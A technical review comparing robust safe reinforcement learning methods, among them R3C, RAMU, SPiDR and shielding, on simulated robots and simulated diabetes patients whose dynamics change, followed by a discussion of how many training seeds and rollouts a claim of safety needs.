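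The 2% limit is not comparable to RAMU's 10% because it applies to an average over the stored data. The network can leave 99 steps in 100 unchanged and alter every reading in the remaining one by 20%, since 0.01 × 0.20² = 0.02². It can make those large changes when they do the most harm, such as when the cart is braking near the edge of its range. RAMU spreads its changes over all steps at random. Queeney and colleagues therefore describe RAMU as robust in a softer sense. It guards against the worst reweighting of a chosen distribution of dynamics, while their own method guards against the worst dynamics in the set.

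#### A penalty on the critic itself

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) presents RP-CRL, a method that adds a penalty, ρ‖w‖, to the training target instead of using alternative next states. Here w contains weights from the critic, and ρ sets how much change in the dynamics to prepare for. Roughly, large weights mean that a small change in the next state could change the estimated cost a lot, so the penalty is larger where an error in the dynamics would matter more.

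RP-CRL also limits a different quantity, the highest cost at any step instead of the total. Leaving out the penalty, the target for this peak cost is

(1 − γ)c + γ max[c, V_peak(s')].

This is useful when the cost measures how serious a violation is, such as how far a cart is outside its range. If the cost is always 0 or 1, the peak is 1 whether the cart leaves its range once or 500 times.

### A penalty for disagreement

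SPiDR, by As and colleagues, starts from domain randomization and tries to correct for its averaging. The agent runs in a randomized simulator as usual. At each step, n other randomized simulators start from the same state, carry out the same action, and report where it leads. SPiDR measures how much they disagree by adding up the variance of each reading in the next state:

v(s, a) = Σ_j Var(s'_{1j}, …, s'_{nj}).

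It then replaces the cost with c + κ v(s, a), where κ is a weight the designer chooses, and trains any ordinary safe agent to keep the average of this higher cost within budget.

For example, five simulators might predict the cart's speed after braking as 1.40, 1.42, 1.44, 1.46 and 1.48 metres per second. The variance is 0.0008, so with κ = 100 the step uses an extra 0.08 of the budget, even if the cart is well inside its range. An episode with 1,000 such steps would use up 80 of a budget of 100 without a single violation. The agent has a reason to move in ways that all the simulators predict similarly, such as by going more slowly. Since the formula adds variances across readings, readings with large numerical values count for more unless the designer rescales them.

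The extra simulation adds little training time on a graphics processor. When As and colleagues tried ensembles of 1 to 128 simulators on three tasks, eight were enough to keep the cost within budget on all three, and training took only slightly longer with up to 32. They also prove a bound on the real-world cost, assuming the randomized simulators are close enough to the real machine.

The penalty may make the agent avoid behaviour that is safe but hard to predict. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) argues that SPiDR can become overly conservative when the range of simulators is wide, and instead adapts the policy once it is in use. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a cautious policy trained with SPiDR as a safe starting point for an agent that keeps learning in the new environment.

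### Checking actions at test time

All the methods so far produce a policy that handles every machine in the same way. Another approach is to work out the robot's dynamics while it is running. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a shield, a filter that can reject a policy's actions.

Before training the policy, they train a set of neural networks g_1, …, g_k on 1,000 episodes of data. A weighted sum of these networks predicts the next state:

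ŝ' = Σ b_i g_i(s, a).

The networks then stay fixed while the weights b_i change. As the robot moves, a least-squares calculation finds the weights that best fit its recent movements, so a robot with low friction gets different weights from one with high friction. The policy receives these weights along with the state, so it can adapt without further training.

At each step, the shield does the following:

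1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard, it carries out the policy's action without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions, and the model predicts the next state for each.
3. Each action gets a safety score, m(ŝ') − 2LΓ. Here m is the predicted safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest hazard, L limits how fast that margin can change with the state, and Γ is an allowance for prediction error.
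4. The shield picks at random among the highest-scoring actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, it picks the action with the highest one.

The allowance Γ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. Kwon and colleagues set Γ so that about 98% of prediction errors should be smaller. If the predicted margin is 0.10 metres, L is 1 and Γ is 0.03, the score is 0.04 and the action is acceptable. If recent predictions have been poor and Γ has grown to 0.06, the score falls to −0.02 and the shield rejects the same action.

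The shield usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, because errors build up in longer predictions. This works for a slow robot that can stop before it reaches a hazard. The cart with the heavy pole needs about 36 cm to stop, so the shield might not intervene until braking can no longer keep the cart in range. Kwon and colleagues partly address this problem during training by adding a term that steers the policy away from actions with high long-term cost. The shield also needs a formula for the safety margin, and its checks made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run.

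In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield that accounts for risks further in the future. They use sampled data to learn a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence. For each state, they then calculate an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent acts as safely as possible and the dynamics are the worst in the set. The agent starts with an allowance, such as a 5% chance of a violation, and the shield tracks how much is left.

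Suppose the agent is still allowed a 5% risk of a violation, and an action could lead to a state from which the chance of a violation is at least 60%. If the worst-case probability of reaching that state is 10%, and the other outcomes are safe, the action carries a 6% risk, so the agent cannot choose it outright. If the worst-case probability is 8%, the risk is 4.8% and the action is allowed. This shield limits the probability of a violation, which is a stricter guarantee than a limit on average cost. However, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues construct it for models with a finite number of states and actions. To use it on a cart-pole or a walking robot, an engineer would first have to divide the continuous states into a finite number of groups without losing the details that matter for safety.

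### What each method needs

These methods solve somewhat different problems, because they assume that the designer has different things available.

| Method | Several simulator settings in training? | Adversary acts in training? | Must the designer say what will change? | Main setting for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe agent | No | No | No | Budget |
| R3C | Yes, for single steps | No | Yes | The perturbed values |
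| Domain randomization | Yes | No | Yes | Width of the range |
| Action-adversarial training | No | Yes | No | How often the adversary acts |
| RAMU | No | No | No | Size of the random changes; weights |
| Optimal Transport Perturbations | No | No; the networks alter only stored data | No | Average size of the learned changes |
| SPiDR | Yes | No | Yes | Weight on disagreement; width of the range |
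| Adaptive shielding | Yes, in its experiments | No | Yes, broadly | Allowed rate of prediction errors |

An engineer who has to train on a real machine cannot change its leg length between episodes and probably doesn't want an adversary controlling it, so the remaining options are RAMU, Optimal Transport Perturbations and the ordinary agent. An engineer with a good simulator and a known source of change, such as a gripper that will carry different loads, has no reason not to use that knowledge in training. If domain randomization is safer than RAMU in a test that varies exactly the parameter randomized during training, the result may be useful to the engineer with the simulator but would help the one without it little.

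Methods trained for the same number of steps do not use equal resources either. In a million steps, SPiDR with eight extra simulators computes nine million next states, and R3C computes several million. RAMU computes one million and gets its other next states by multiplication. If simulation is slow, comparing methods at equal computing time would be more informative than comparing them at equal steps.

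Differences between methods' scores can also come partly from the underlying learning algorithm. Mankowitz and colleagues built R3C on D4PG and DMPO, while Queeney and Benosman built RAMU on CRPO, so nobody can tell from the two papers' scores which way of handling changed dynamics is better. Chen and colleagues found that gains in robustness depend on both the robust method and the strength of the base learner. Queeney and Benosman's comparison avoids this problem because every method in it uses CRPO.

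The settings in the last column are harder to equalise because they have no common unit. Training against an adversary that acts 5% of the time is not obviously more or less cautious than training with random changes that average 10%. A method may look safer than another only because its designers chose a more cautious setting, which often also lowers its reward. Researchers could run each method at several settings and plot cost against reward. If one method has lower cost than another at every level of reward, its advantage does not come from the choice of setting.

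## Which methods stayed within budget in head-to-head tests?

In simulated comparisons, most robust training methods have reduced safety violations without eliminating them. It is harder to say which method is best, because researchers have used different tasks, budgets and measures, and have mostly tested methods they developed themselves.

### One fixed policy, growing changes

Mankowitz and colleagues first tested whether changed dynamics cause constraint violations. They trained an ordinary constrained agent, built on D4PG, on ten tasks with the cart-pole, walker and quadruped. In each nominal environment, the agent learned to do the task and keep its expected cost within the limit. They then froze the policy and changed one physical parameter at a time. As the changes grew, return fell and overshoot rose.

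The policy stayed within its limit before the dynamics changed, so the change must have caused the overshoot. Return also fell, so a designer watching only return would still have noticed a problem. A later test with a drawer shows that return does not always fall when a robot exceeds its limit.

The training records for one walker task help explain why an ordinary agent has so little protection against changed dynamics. The ordinary agent, here built on DMPO, could meet the cost limit in the nominal environment without giving up any reward. Its weight λ on cost therefore quickly fell to zero, and it trained almost as if there were no limit. It did poorly on the constraint when thigh lengths were altered. R3C estimated a higher worst-case cost, so it kept λ positive. It met the limit in both the nominal and the held-out environment.

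### Which part of R3C reduced violations?

Mankowitz and colleagues compared R3C with versions that use the worst case for only reward or only cost, and with the soft version, which averages the reward estimates. The table gives means over six tasks and all their held-out environments, and expresses overshoot as cost per step.

| Worst case used for | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
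|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary constrained agent) | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Cost, with averaged reward | 723 | 0.12 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Both (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Preparing for the worst-case reward raised the return but barely changed how far the agent exceeded its budget. Preparing for the worst-case cost reduced this overshoot by about 40%, and preparing for both reduced it by almost half. An agent that performs well under changed dynamics is therefore not necessarily safer, and it has to prepare for higher costs as well.

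R3C's remaining overshoot is large. On five of the six tasks, the budget is 0.1 or 0.115 per step, so an overshoot of 0.10 adds 100 violations to the 100 or 115 allowed in a 1,000-step episode.

The sixth task, the quadruped with the looser budget, cannot account for all of this overshoot. Even if it reached the maximum overshoot of 0.3 in every test, the mean across the other five tasks would have to be (6 × 0.10 − 0.3) / 5 = 0.06, more than half their budgets, to produce the overall average of 0.10. The best method in this comparison therefore exceeded its budget often, or by a large amount when it did, or both.

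R3C's advantage was clearest under the largest changes. Its soft version did about as well under small changes but tended to fall behind as the changes grew.

### Seven methods on five tasks

Queeney and Benosman compared RAMU with several alternatives on the cart-pole, walker and quadruped. Queeney and colleagues then added Optimal Transport Perturbations and a stronger form of adversarial training. The reward and cost columns are relative to the ordinary safe agent, which scores 1.00 on both.

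| Method | Cases within budget | Relative reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe agent | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training, 5% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Optimal Transport Perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
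| Adversarial training, 10% | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Five of these rows have identical figures in both papers. The second paper almost certainly reused the earlier results, so it does not count as a repeat of the experiment.

The ordinary safe agent went over budget in 49% of cases. Domain randomization with the right parameter cut that to 24%, and the two safest methods, Optimal Transport Perturbations and adversarial training at 10%, cut it to 12% or 13%. Queeney and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these two in safety or cost, but Optimal Transport Perturbations earned significantly more reward. It was also significantly safer than all the other methods they compared it with.

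Domain randomization helped very little when it varied the wrong parameter. Its agents went over budget in 45% of cases, and their relative cost was slightly higher than the ordinary agent's. On the cart-pole, agents trained with varied pole masses failed more often under changed pole lengths than agents trained with no variation. Domain randomization may therefore not help a designer who guesses wrong about what will change.

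The plain-average version of RAMU makes the same random changes to the next states as the full method but weights them equally. It stayed within budget in 74% of cases, so the random changes account for 23 points of RAMU's 29-point gain over the ordinary agent. Giving more weight to bad outcomes added the other six. This weighting had a larger effect on cost, lowering it from 0.67 to 0.51 times the ordinary agent's. The weighting may have made many failures less severe without bringing the policy back within budget.

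### No method was safest on every robot

Adversarial training did best on the two quadruped tasks, where the 10% version had almost no violations. Optimal Transport Perturbations stayed within budget more often than adversarial training on the cart-pole task and both walker tasks. It met the constraint more reliably than RAMU on four of the five tasks. RAMU was at least as safe as both versions of domain randomization on four of the five tasks.

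The overall percentages therefore depend on the mix of robots. Two of the five tasks use a quadruped, and adversarial training at 10% and Optimal Transport Perturbations are only one point apart. Replacing one quadruped task with another walker task could easily put Optimal Transport Perturbations first. An engineer with a four-legged robot would learn more from the quadruped results than from the average.

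### How much depends on the underlying algorithm?

All the methods in the table use CRPO. Queeney and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a Lagrangian method.

| Learning algorithm | Agent | Training time within budget | Test cases within budget | Relative reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | Ordinary safe agent | 97% | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CRPO | Optimal Transport Perturbations | 98% | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
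| Lagrangian | Ordinary safe agent | 85% | 62% | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Lagrangian | Optimal Transport Perturbations | 91% | 92% | 1.05 | 0.25 |

Optimal Transport Perturbations raised the share of test cases in which the agent was safe by 36 percentage points with one learning algorithm and 30 with the other, so its benefit does not depend on CRPO. Replacing CRPO with the Lagrangian method raised the ordinary agent's share by 11 points without any robust training. That is more than the 6-point gap between domain randomization (76%) and adversarial training (82%). If two papers use different learning algorithms, a difference of a few points between their robust methods could easily come from the algorithms.

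The Lagrangian agents were less safe during training. Queeney and colleagues suggest that these agents may have done better in the tests because they had explored more unsafe behaviour. Most of the improvement came from one task, the walking quadruped, so it may not carry over to other robots.

### SPiDR on six simulated tasks

In 2025, As and colleagues tested SPiDR on tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, Safety Gym and a simulator of a remote-controlled race car. They ran each experiment with five seeds and compared SPiDR with domain randomization, RAMU, and a safe agent trained only in the nominal environment. SPiDR's average cost in the test environments was within budget on all six tasks.

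The nominal agent and domain randomization did not do as well. According to the paper, they "fail to satisfy the constraints across all tasks", which could mean that they failed on every task or on at least one of the six. Domain randomization was trained with a cost limit, so the lack of one cannot explain its failures.

RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well on the tasks from the Real-World RL Suite. But only SPiDR stayed within budget on the race car, where the test simulator included physical effects missing from the training simulator. These effects are a harder change than a longer pole, because no setting of the training simulator reproduces them. SPiDR's penalty may discourage the movements most affected by the missing physics.

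SPiDR also stayed within budget on a version of the cart-pole task where the policy received only small greyscale images. During training, however, the penalty still used the exact state of the simulated cart and pole. A good simulator can provide that state, which is usually unavailable when training from a real camera.

Unlike R3C, SPiDR met the budget on every task. But these results are averages over five seeds, so individual policies may have exceeded it. The SPiDR paper's six tasks also only partly overlap with the five in the earlier comparison, and its graphs do not give a percentage to compare with 87% or 88%.

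### The drawer test did not isolate robustness

Chen and colleagues found the most striking gap in these comparisons in 2026, on the drawer task. PPO with domain randomization matched SPiDR-PPO's 99.6% success rate but stayed within budget in 0% of episodes, compared with 84% for SPiDR-PPO.

A high success rate clearly did not rule out violations. This test cannot show whether domain randomization keeps an agent safe under changed dynamics, because the randomized PPO agent apparently never trained on the cost. Chen and colleagues list a cost budget, and settings for enforcing it, only for RAMU-PPO and SPiDR-PPO. They describe the joint-limit cost as a measure for comparing "unconstrained and constrained learners" in the evaluation.

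An agent trained only on reward isn't penalized for moving its joints near their limits, even with the original drawer. If changed dynamics had caused the violations, the agent would probably have stayed within budget in at least some episodes under the milder settings, but it never did. SPiDR-PPO trained with both a cost limit and a penalty for uncertain dynamics, so the 84-point gap reflects both differences.

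A fairer comparison would give the randomized PPO agent the same cost limit as SPiDR-PPO but no penalty. The difference between the two agents would then show the penalty's effect. The tests by As and colleagues include this kind of comparison, so they are better evidence for SPiDR's robustness than the drawer result, even though the drawer result looks more dramatic.

RAMU-PPO did train with a cost limit on the drawer task, but only in the nominal environment, while SPiDR-PPO trained with varied dynamics. RAMU-PPO is also an adaptation of RAMU, which its developers designed for a different family of learning algorithms. If RAMU-PPO does worse than SPiDR-PPO, either difference could be the cause.

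On the G1 humanoid, Chen and colleagues again found that good performance did not guarantee safety. When commands were delayed, the two policies with the best task scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of the episodes. Chen and colleagues conclude that only the robust safe methods, and SPiDR-PPO in particular, scored well on both performance and safety across the two robots.

Their much larger comparison of 220 changed settings had no cost budget, but it shows how robust methods hold up as changes grow. The robust methods' lead over standard methods in normalized task score shrank from 10.3 points under the smallest changes to 5.1 under the largest. R3C's advantage, by contrast, was clearest under large changes. The difference may come partly from the scoring, since R3C's advantage was in penalized return, which counts violations. R3C had also trained on settings chosen with the test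 parameter in mind.

### Unseen patients

Dynamics also vary between patients. The same dose of insulin can affect two people with diabetes quite differently, and a program that recommends doses usually cannot observe why. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used simulated patients to test whether safe agents trained on some patients remain safe for others.

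One study tested eight common safe learning algorithms on three groups of simulated patients: people with type 1 diabetes who use an insulin pump, and people with type 2 diabetes with and without a pump. Each group was divided into three age groups, giving 72 combinations of algorithm and patient group. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, which the patient may not accept. It can read the patient's glucose level and recent meals but not, for example, their sensitivity to insulin. The safety problem is similar to the one in continuous control tasks such as moving a robot's joints, although the agent's choices here are discrete.

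Policies that met their constraints on the training patients often broke safety requirements on new ones, across diabetes types, age groups and algorithm families. The eight algorithms assume fixed dynamics, so the study tests ordinary safe agents and gives little evidence about R3C, RAMU or the other robust methods. It is closer to the fixed-policy test by Mankowitz and colleagues, but it changes the patient instead of making the pole heavier.

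Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that adapts its predictions to each patient. It pairs the policy's most likely insulin doses with each possible meal and predicts the patient's glucose level over the following period. It then lowers the probability of doses that lead to dangerous predicted levels. For the strong baselines PPO-Lag and CPO, the shield added 13% to 14% to Time-in-Range, a clinical measure of how much of the time a patient's glucose stays at a safe level.

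Part of that gain may come from a fixed rule rather than from prediction. If glucose falls below 60 milligrams per decilitre, the rule blocks insulin and gives the patient carbohydrates, whatever the model predicts. Between 60 and 80, the shield turns its predictions off because small measurement errors made it overreact. Readings below 70 already count as too low, so the policy acts without the shield's protection between 60 and 70, which is part of the dangerous range. The study supports adding a safety check while the policy is in use, but the overall improvement does not show how much came from learning each patient's dynamics and how much from the emergency rule.

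### What does the extra safety cost?

A robust policy often gives up some reward in the nominal environment, where the dynamics are unchanged. Queeney and colleagues found that Optimal Transport Perturbations earned less than the ordinary safe agent there in most cases, but earned 6% more on average across the test environments.

Whether a robust policy is worthwhile depends on how often the machine changes. Suppose it earns 5% less reward than an ordinary policy on a new machine and 10% more on a worn one. The two policies earn the same overall if the machine is worn a third of the time, and the robust one earns more if the machine is worn more often. A designer who cares about the budget might accept the lower reward even for a machine that seldom changes, because the reward figures do not include the harm from violations.

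Among the robust methods, the safer ones tended to earn less reward. Domain randomization earned the most, at 1.14, and was within budget in 76% of cases. The figures were 1.08 and 80% for RAMU, 1.06 and 87% for Optimal Transport Perturbations, and 0.95 and 88% for adversarial training at 10%. Adversarial training at 10% was thus safer than Optimal Transport Perturbations by one percentage point, but earned about a tenth less reward. At 5%, it did slightly worse than Optimal Transport Perturbations on both measures.

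These reward figures also include reward that agents earned while over budget. A walker that moves its joints too fast still earns full reward for walking, so some of domain randomization's lead may come from behaviour that the constraint is meant to prevent. Making agents robust would probably also reduce their reward more if the safety limits were tighter than the ones Queeney and Benosman chose.

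Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their robust agents may be more conservative than necessary, for example on the walker task with altered thigh lengths. A policy needs to leave some of its budget unused on a new machine to stay safe when the machine is worn. But if much of the budget is still unused after the change, the policy could probably have earned more reward.

Adversarial training had the highest total cost during training on the quadruped tasks because its adversary was designed to cause violations, though it had almost no violations on those tasks after training. Optimal Transport Perturbations had the lowest training cost of the methods in that comparison.

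SPiDR's caution seems to have reduced performance only slightly in tests reported by its developers, As and colleagues. They name four of their six tasks on which SPiDR came close to the best achievable result in the test environment. The extra computation was also modest, as training on the image version of the cart-pole took about 33 minutes with SPiDR and 30 without it.

### Which results have other groups confirmed?

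The most reliable finding is that an agent can be safe in its training environment and unsafe after the dynamics change. Mankowitz and colleagues, Queeney and colleagues, As and colleagues, and Kwon and colleagues (in the diabetes study) all found this, each using different software. Their tests covered walking robots, a race car and simulated patients, and the agents used many learning algorithms.

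Evidence from more than one group also supports the weakness of domain randomization. Queeney and Benosman trained randomized agents with a cost limit, as did As and colleagues, and both groups found that the agents often went over budget in the test environments. For the reasons above, the drawer result is not a third confirmation.

The evidence for individual robust methods is thinner.

| Method | Results from its developers | Results from others in these comparisons |
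|---|---|---|
| R3C | Overshoot reduced by almost half on six tasks | None |
| RAMU | Within budget in 80% of cases on five tasks | Similar to SPiDR on tasks from the Real-World RL Suite; over budget on the race car |
| Optimal Transport Perturbations | Within budget in 87% of cases on the same five tasks | None |
| SPiDR | Average cost within budget on six tasks | Within budget in 84% of drawer episodes |

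RAMU has the most independent support, because As and colleagues had no stake in its success and found it competitive on the suite where its developers had reported good results. The drawer test of SPiDR is not fully independent, because Laixi Shi is an author of both the SPiDR paper and RobustRLlib.

None of these comparisons includes both R3C and a later method, or both Optimal Transport Perturbations and SPiDR, so these results don't show which of the four is safest. The percentages from 51% to 88% all come from one code repository and two papers with the same lead author, and no other group in these comparisons has checked how the methods rank within that range.

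## How many runs does a claim of safety need?

Most of the safety percentages in these comparisons come from many test episodes but only five training runs per task. Whether five runs are enough depends on what the data are meant to show.

### One policy or a training method?

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to one rat in a maze and a training algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Watching one rat run the maze a thousand times would reveal a lot about that rat but very little about the others.

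An engineer who is about to install a policy on a robot should test that policy over many rollouts (complete episodes with the policy held fixed). A researcher who recommends a training method is making a claim about policies that other people will train, so the evidence should come from policies trained with many different random seeds. If only five policies were trained, running more episodes with each adds little evidence about the method.

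Running more rollouts takes much less computation than training policies with more seeds. Three hundred rollouts of 1,000 steps take 300,000 simulator steps, while training a single policy in these experiments took a million steps plus the computation for learning. If the engineer trains several policies and keeps the one that tests best, that policy needs a fresh set of rollouts, because its good result may have been partly luck.

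### Seeds, rollouts and environments

The random seed can greatly affect results. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes four policies trained on the same demonstrations for a low-cost robot arm. Each policy had ten rollouts, and the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of them, respectively, although the policies' errors on held-out data differed by only about 1%.

Rollouts of one policy vary less in some simulators than in others. The tasks Queeney and colleagues used have deterministic dynamics, so two rollouts of a policy in the same environment can differ only because of their starting states or randomness in the policy's actions.

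Researchers choose which environments to test. A policy that is safe with a pole length of 1.10 is very likely safe at 1.11, so testing more lengths in between makes the cost curve smoother but adds little evidence about the training method. Evenly spaced values are also not a random sample of the conditions a robot will meet. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) derives confidence intervals for a policy's average score over a distribution of environments, but this requires drawing the environments at random from that distribution.

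In a single environment, with k seeds and m rollouts of each policy, the variance of the mean cost is

σ_s² / k + σ_r² / (km),

where σ_s is the standard deviation between policies' expected costs and σ_r is the standard deviation between rollouts of one policy. More rollouts shrink only the second term. If σ_s is 40 and σ_r is 60, for example, the standard errors are:

| Design | Rollouts in total | Standard error of the mean cost |
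|---|---|---|
| 5 seeds, 10 rollouts each | 50 | 19.8 |
| 5 seeds, 100 rollouts each | 500 | 18.1 |
| 50 seeds, 1 rollout each | 50 | 10.2 |

Ten times as many rollouts barely help, while ten times as many seeds cut the error almost in half without any extra rollouts.

### How 500 results can be worth 25

With 20 test values per task, five tasks and five seeds, a method has 500 policy–environment pairs. If these were independent, a result of 80% safe would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. But a policy that is unsafe with one long pole is probably unsafe with the next one too. If ρ is the correlation between two results from the same policy, the N pairs are worth about

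N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results, where m is now the number of environments per policy.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent results | 95% margin around 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 3.5 points |
| 0.2 | 104 | 7.7 points |
| 0.5 | 48 | 11.4 points |
| 1 | 25 | 15.7 points |

At ρ = 1, each policy is either safe in all 20 environments or unsafe in all of them, so testing it in more than one adds no information. The published percentages are not enough to calculate ρ, so the true margin could be between 3.5 and 16 points.

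Some recent robotics papers count more carefully. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026) tests each policy in 128 environments but counts the policy as one result. *PAVE* (2026) treats three seeds with 100 trials each as a sample of three, not 300.

In the drawer test by Chen and colleagues, SPiDR-PPO's score of 84% comes from at least 1,792 episodes. If those episodes were independent, the 95% margin would be under 2 points, but they come from only three policies. If those policies had scored 74%, 84% and 94%, the margin for the training method would be about 25 points.

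### What zero failures can show

Suppose a policy or method has a true failure rate p. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

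To test a claim about a training method, each trial is a training run with a new seed, and a failure is a run whose policy exceeds the safety budget. Five safe policies out of five are still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a method that produces an unsafe policy almost half the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 seeds with no failures. At the speed that Queeney and colleagues report, those runs would take about 60 days on one graphics processor for one method on one task.

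For a claim about one policy, a trial is a rollout and a failure is an episode that exceeds the budget. Running 299 trials is feasible, but the bound applies only to the environment, or the random mix of environments, in which the rollouts took place. A single failure raises the number of trials required from 299 to 473.

Published bounds for the same data can differ slightly. After 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, which allows a failure rate of up to 16.8%. The formula above gives 14% because it puts the whole 5% on one side, while *Physical AI* uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side.

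Rare bad policies are a realistic worry. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN, a widely used learning algorithm, performed very badly in about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task. At that rate, there is about a 60% chance that ten runs include no bad one, and about a 77% chance with five runs. In their example, ten good runs produced confidence intervals that were too narrow and excluded the true average. The only solution was more runs, because no formula can account for a kind of failure that never appeared in the data.

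### Errors near the budget line

A percentage safe turns each measured average cost into a verdict of safe or unsafe. Suppose the budget is 100, the cost varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 30, and the researchers run ten rollouts. The average then has a standard error of about 9.5. If its errors are roughly normal, the chances of a wrong verdict are:

| True expected cost | Chance of the wrong verdict |
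|---|---|
| 70 | 0.1% |
| 90 | 15% |
| 95 | 30% |
| 105 | 30% |
| 130 | 0.1% |

These errors cancel out only if about as many policies have true costs just below the budget as just above it. If every policy had a true cost of 95, all would be safe, but the test would report about 70% as safe. Costs this close to the budget are common because agents tend to use the whole budget.

A small number of rollouts can also underestimate the cost of a policy that fails rarely but severely. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 900 in 15% of episodes and none in the rest. Its expected cost is 135, which is over budget. But ten rollouts will contain at most one bad episode about 54% of the time, giving a measured average of 0 or 90, which is within budget, so the policy is more likely to pass than to fail.

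Mean overshoot is biased upward when the true cost is near the budget, because random errors count only when they put the measured cost above the budget. If the true cost is exactly at the budget of 100, with the same standard error of 9.5, the true overshoot is zero but the measured overshoot averages about 3.8.

Estimates of worst-environment cost also tend to be too high. If a policy has a true cost of 90 in each of 20 environments, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard error of 9.5, the highest estimate will average about 108. The policy would look unsafe in its worst environment although it is within budget in all of them. This bias grows with the number of environments.

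A second batch of rollouts can correct the bias that comes from reporting the highest of several noisy averages. Researchers use the first batch only to find the environment with the highest average cost, then run the policy there again and report the new average. This is an unbiased estimate of the policy's cost in that environment, although another environment may have a higher true cost.

### The t-tests behind "significantly safer"

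The main table in Queeney and Benosman has no intervals or significance tests. Queeney and colleagues added paired t-tests, comparing Optimal Transport Perturbations with each of six other methods. A paired t-test takes the difference d between two methods in each of n matched cases and calculates

t = mean(d) / (s_d / √n),

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. A large t is unlikely if the methods are equally good on average. The test assumes that the n differences are independent and that their mean is roughly normal.

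The paper does not state what counts as a pair. It could be two policies with the same seed number in the same environment, two averages for the same environment, or two averages for the same task. Depending on the definition, there could be hundreds of pairs or only five. If all 20 environments showed the same difference for a given pair of policies, counting each one separately would multiply t by about √20, or 4.5, so a difference that could easily arise by chance could look highly significant.

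When comparing methods, it makes sense to match results by environment, since a very long pole is hard for every method. There is less reason to match them by seed number, because the same number does not give two different training setups the same random events. For this reason, *Same Label, Different Interface* treats the policies as independent even though it reuses seed numbers across conditions.

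The reported percentages allow a rough check without the individual results. For a given average, the policies differ most if each is either safe everywhere or unsafe everywhere. In that worst case, with 25 policies per method, the 36-point gap between Optimal Transport Perturbations (87%) and the ordinary safe agent (51%) is three times its standard error of 12 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 7-point gap between Optimal Transport Perturbations and RAMU (80%) would have a standard error of about 10 points. The difference is significant in the t-test, but without the paired results, a reader can't tell whether it would appear again with new seeds.

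Running many tests also produces false positives. Six methods and three measures make 18 comparisons, and if no real differences existed, about one would still look significant at the 5% level by chance. Patterson and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each comparison here would need p below 0.0028. Queeney and colleagues mark 13 of the 18 as significant, far more than chance would produce, so dependence between the results is a bigger concern than the number of tests.

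A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. In another table, the ordinary agent was within budget for 97% of training and Optimal Transport Perturbations for 98%, a significant difference under the test. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend intervals instead of significance tests partly because an interval shows how large the difference might be.

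### Resampling whole policies

Agarwal and colleagues calculate their intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples training runs separately within each task. For a safety sweep with five seeds per task, the procedure is:

1. For each task, draw five policies at random from the five trained ones, allowing repeats. Keep all of a policy's environments and rollouts together.
2. Calculate the percentage safe, mean overshoot or other measure from the policies drawn.
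3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two methods, the researchers would calculate the difference between them in each repetition.

Ignoring the variation between seeds can change a conclusion. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of learning from long-term records of people and households, averaging over five seeds before resampling the households gave an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075 for an improvement. Resampling the seeds as well widened the interval to between −0.0031 and 0.0128, which includes zero, so the paper reports no effect.

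The bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games and found that the intervals worked well with about ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. It also fails when every policy passes, because every resample then has a 100% pass rate and the interval has no width. With five seeds, the zero-failure formula still gives an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. Cluster-robust formulas, which adjust a standard error for grouped data, are an alternative, but *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) notes that they can also be unreliable with few runs.

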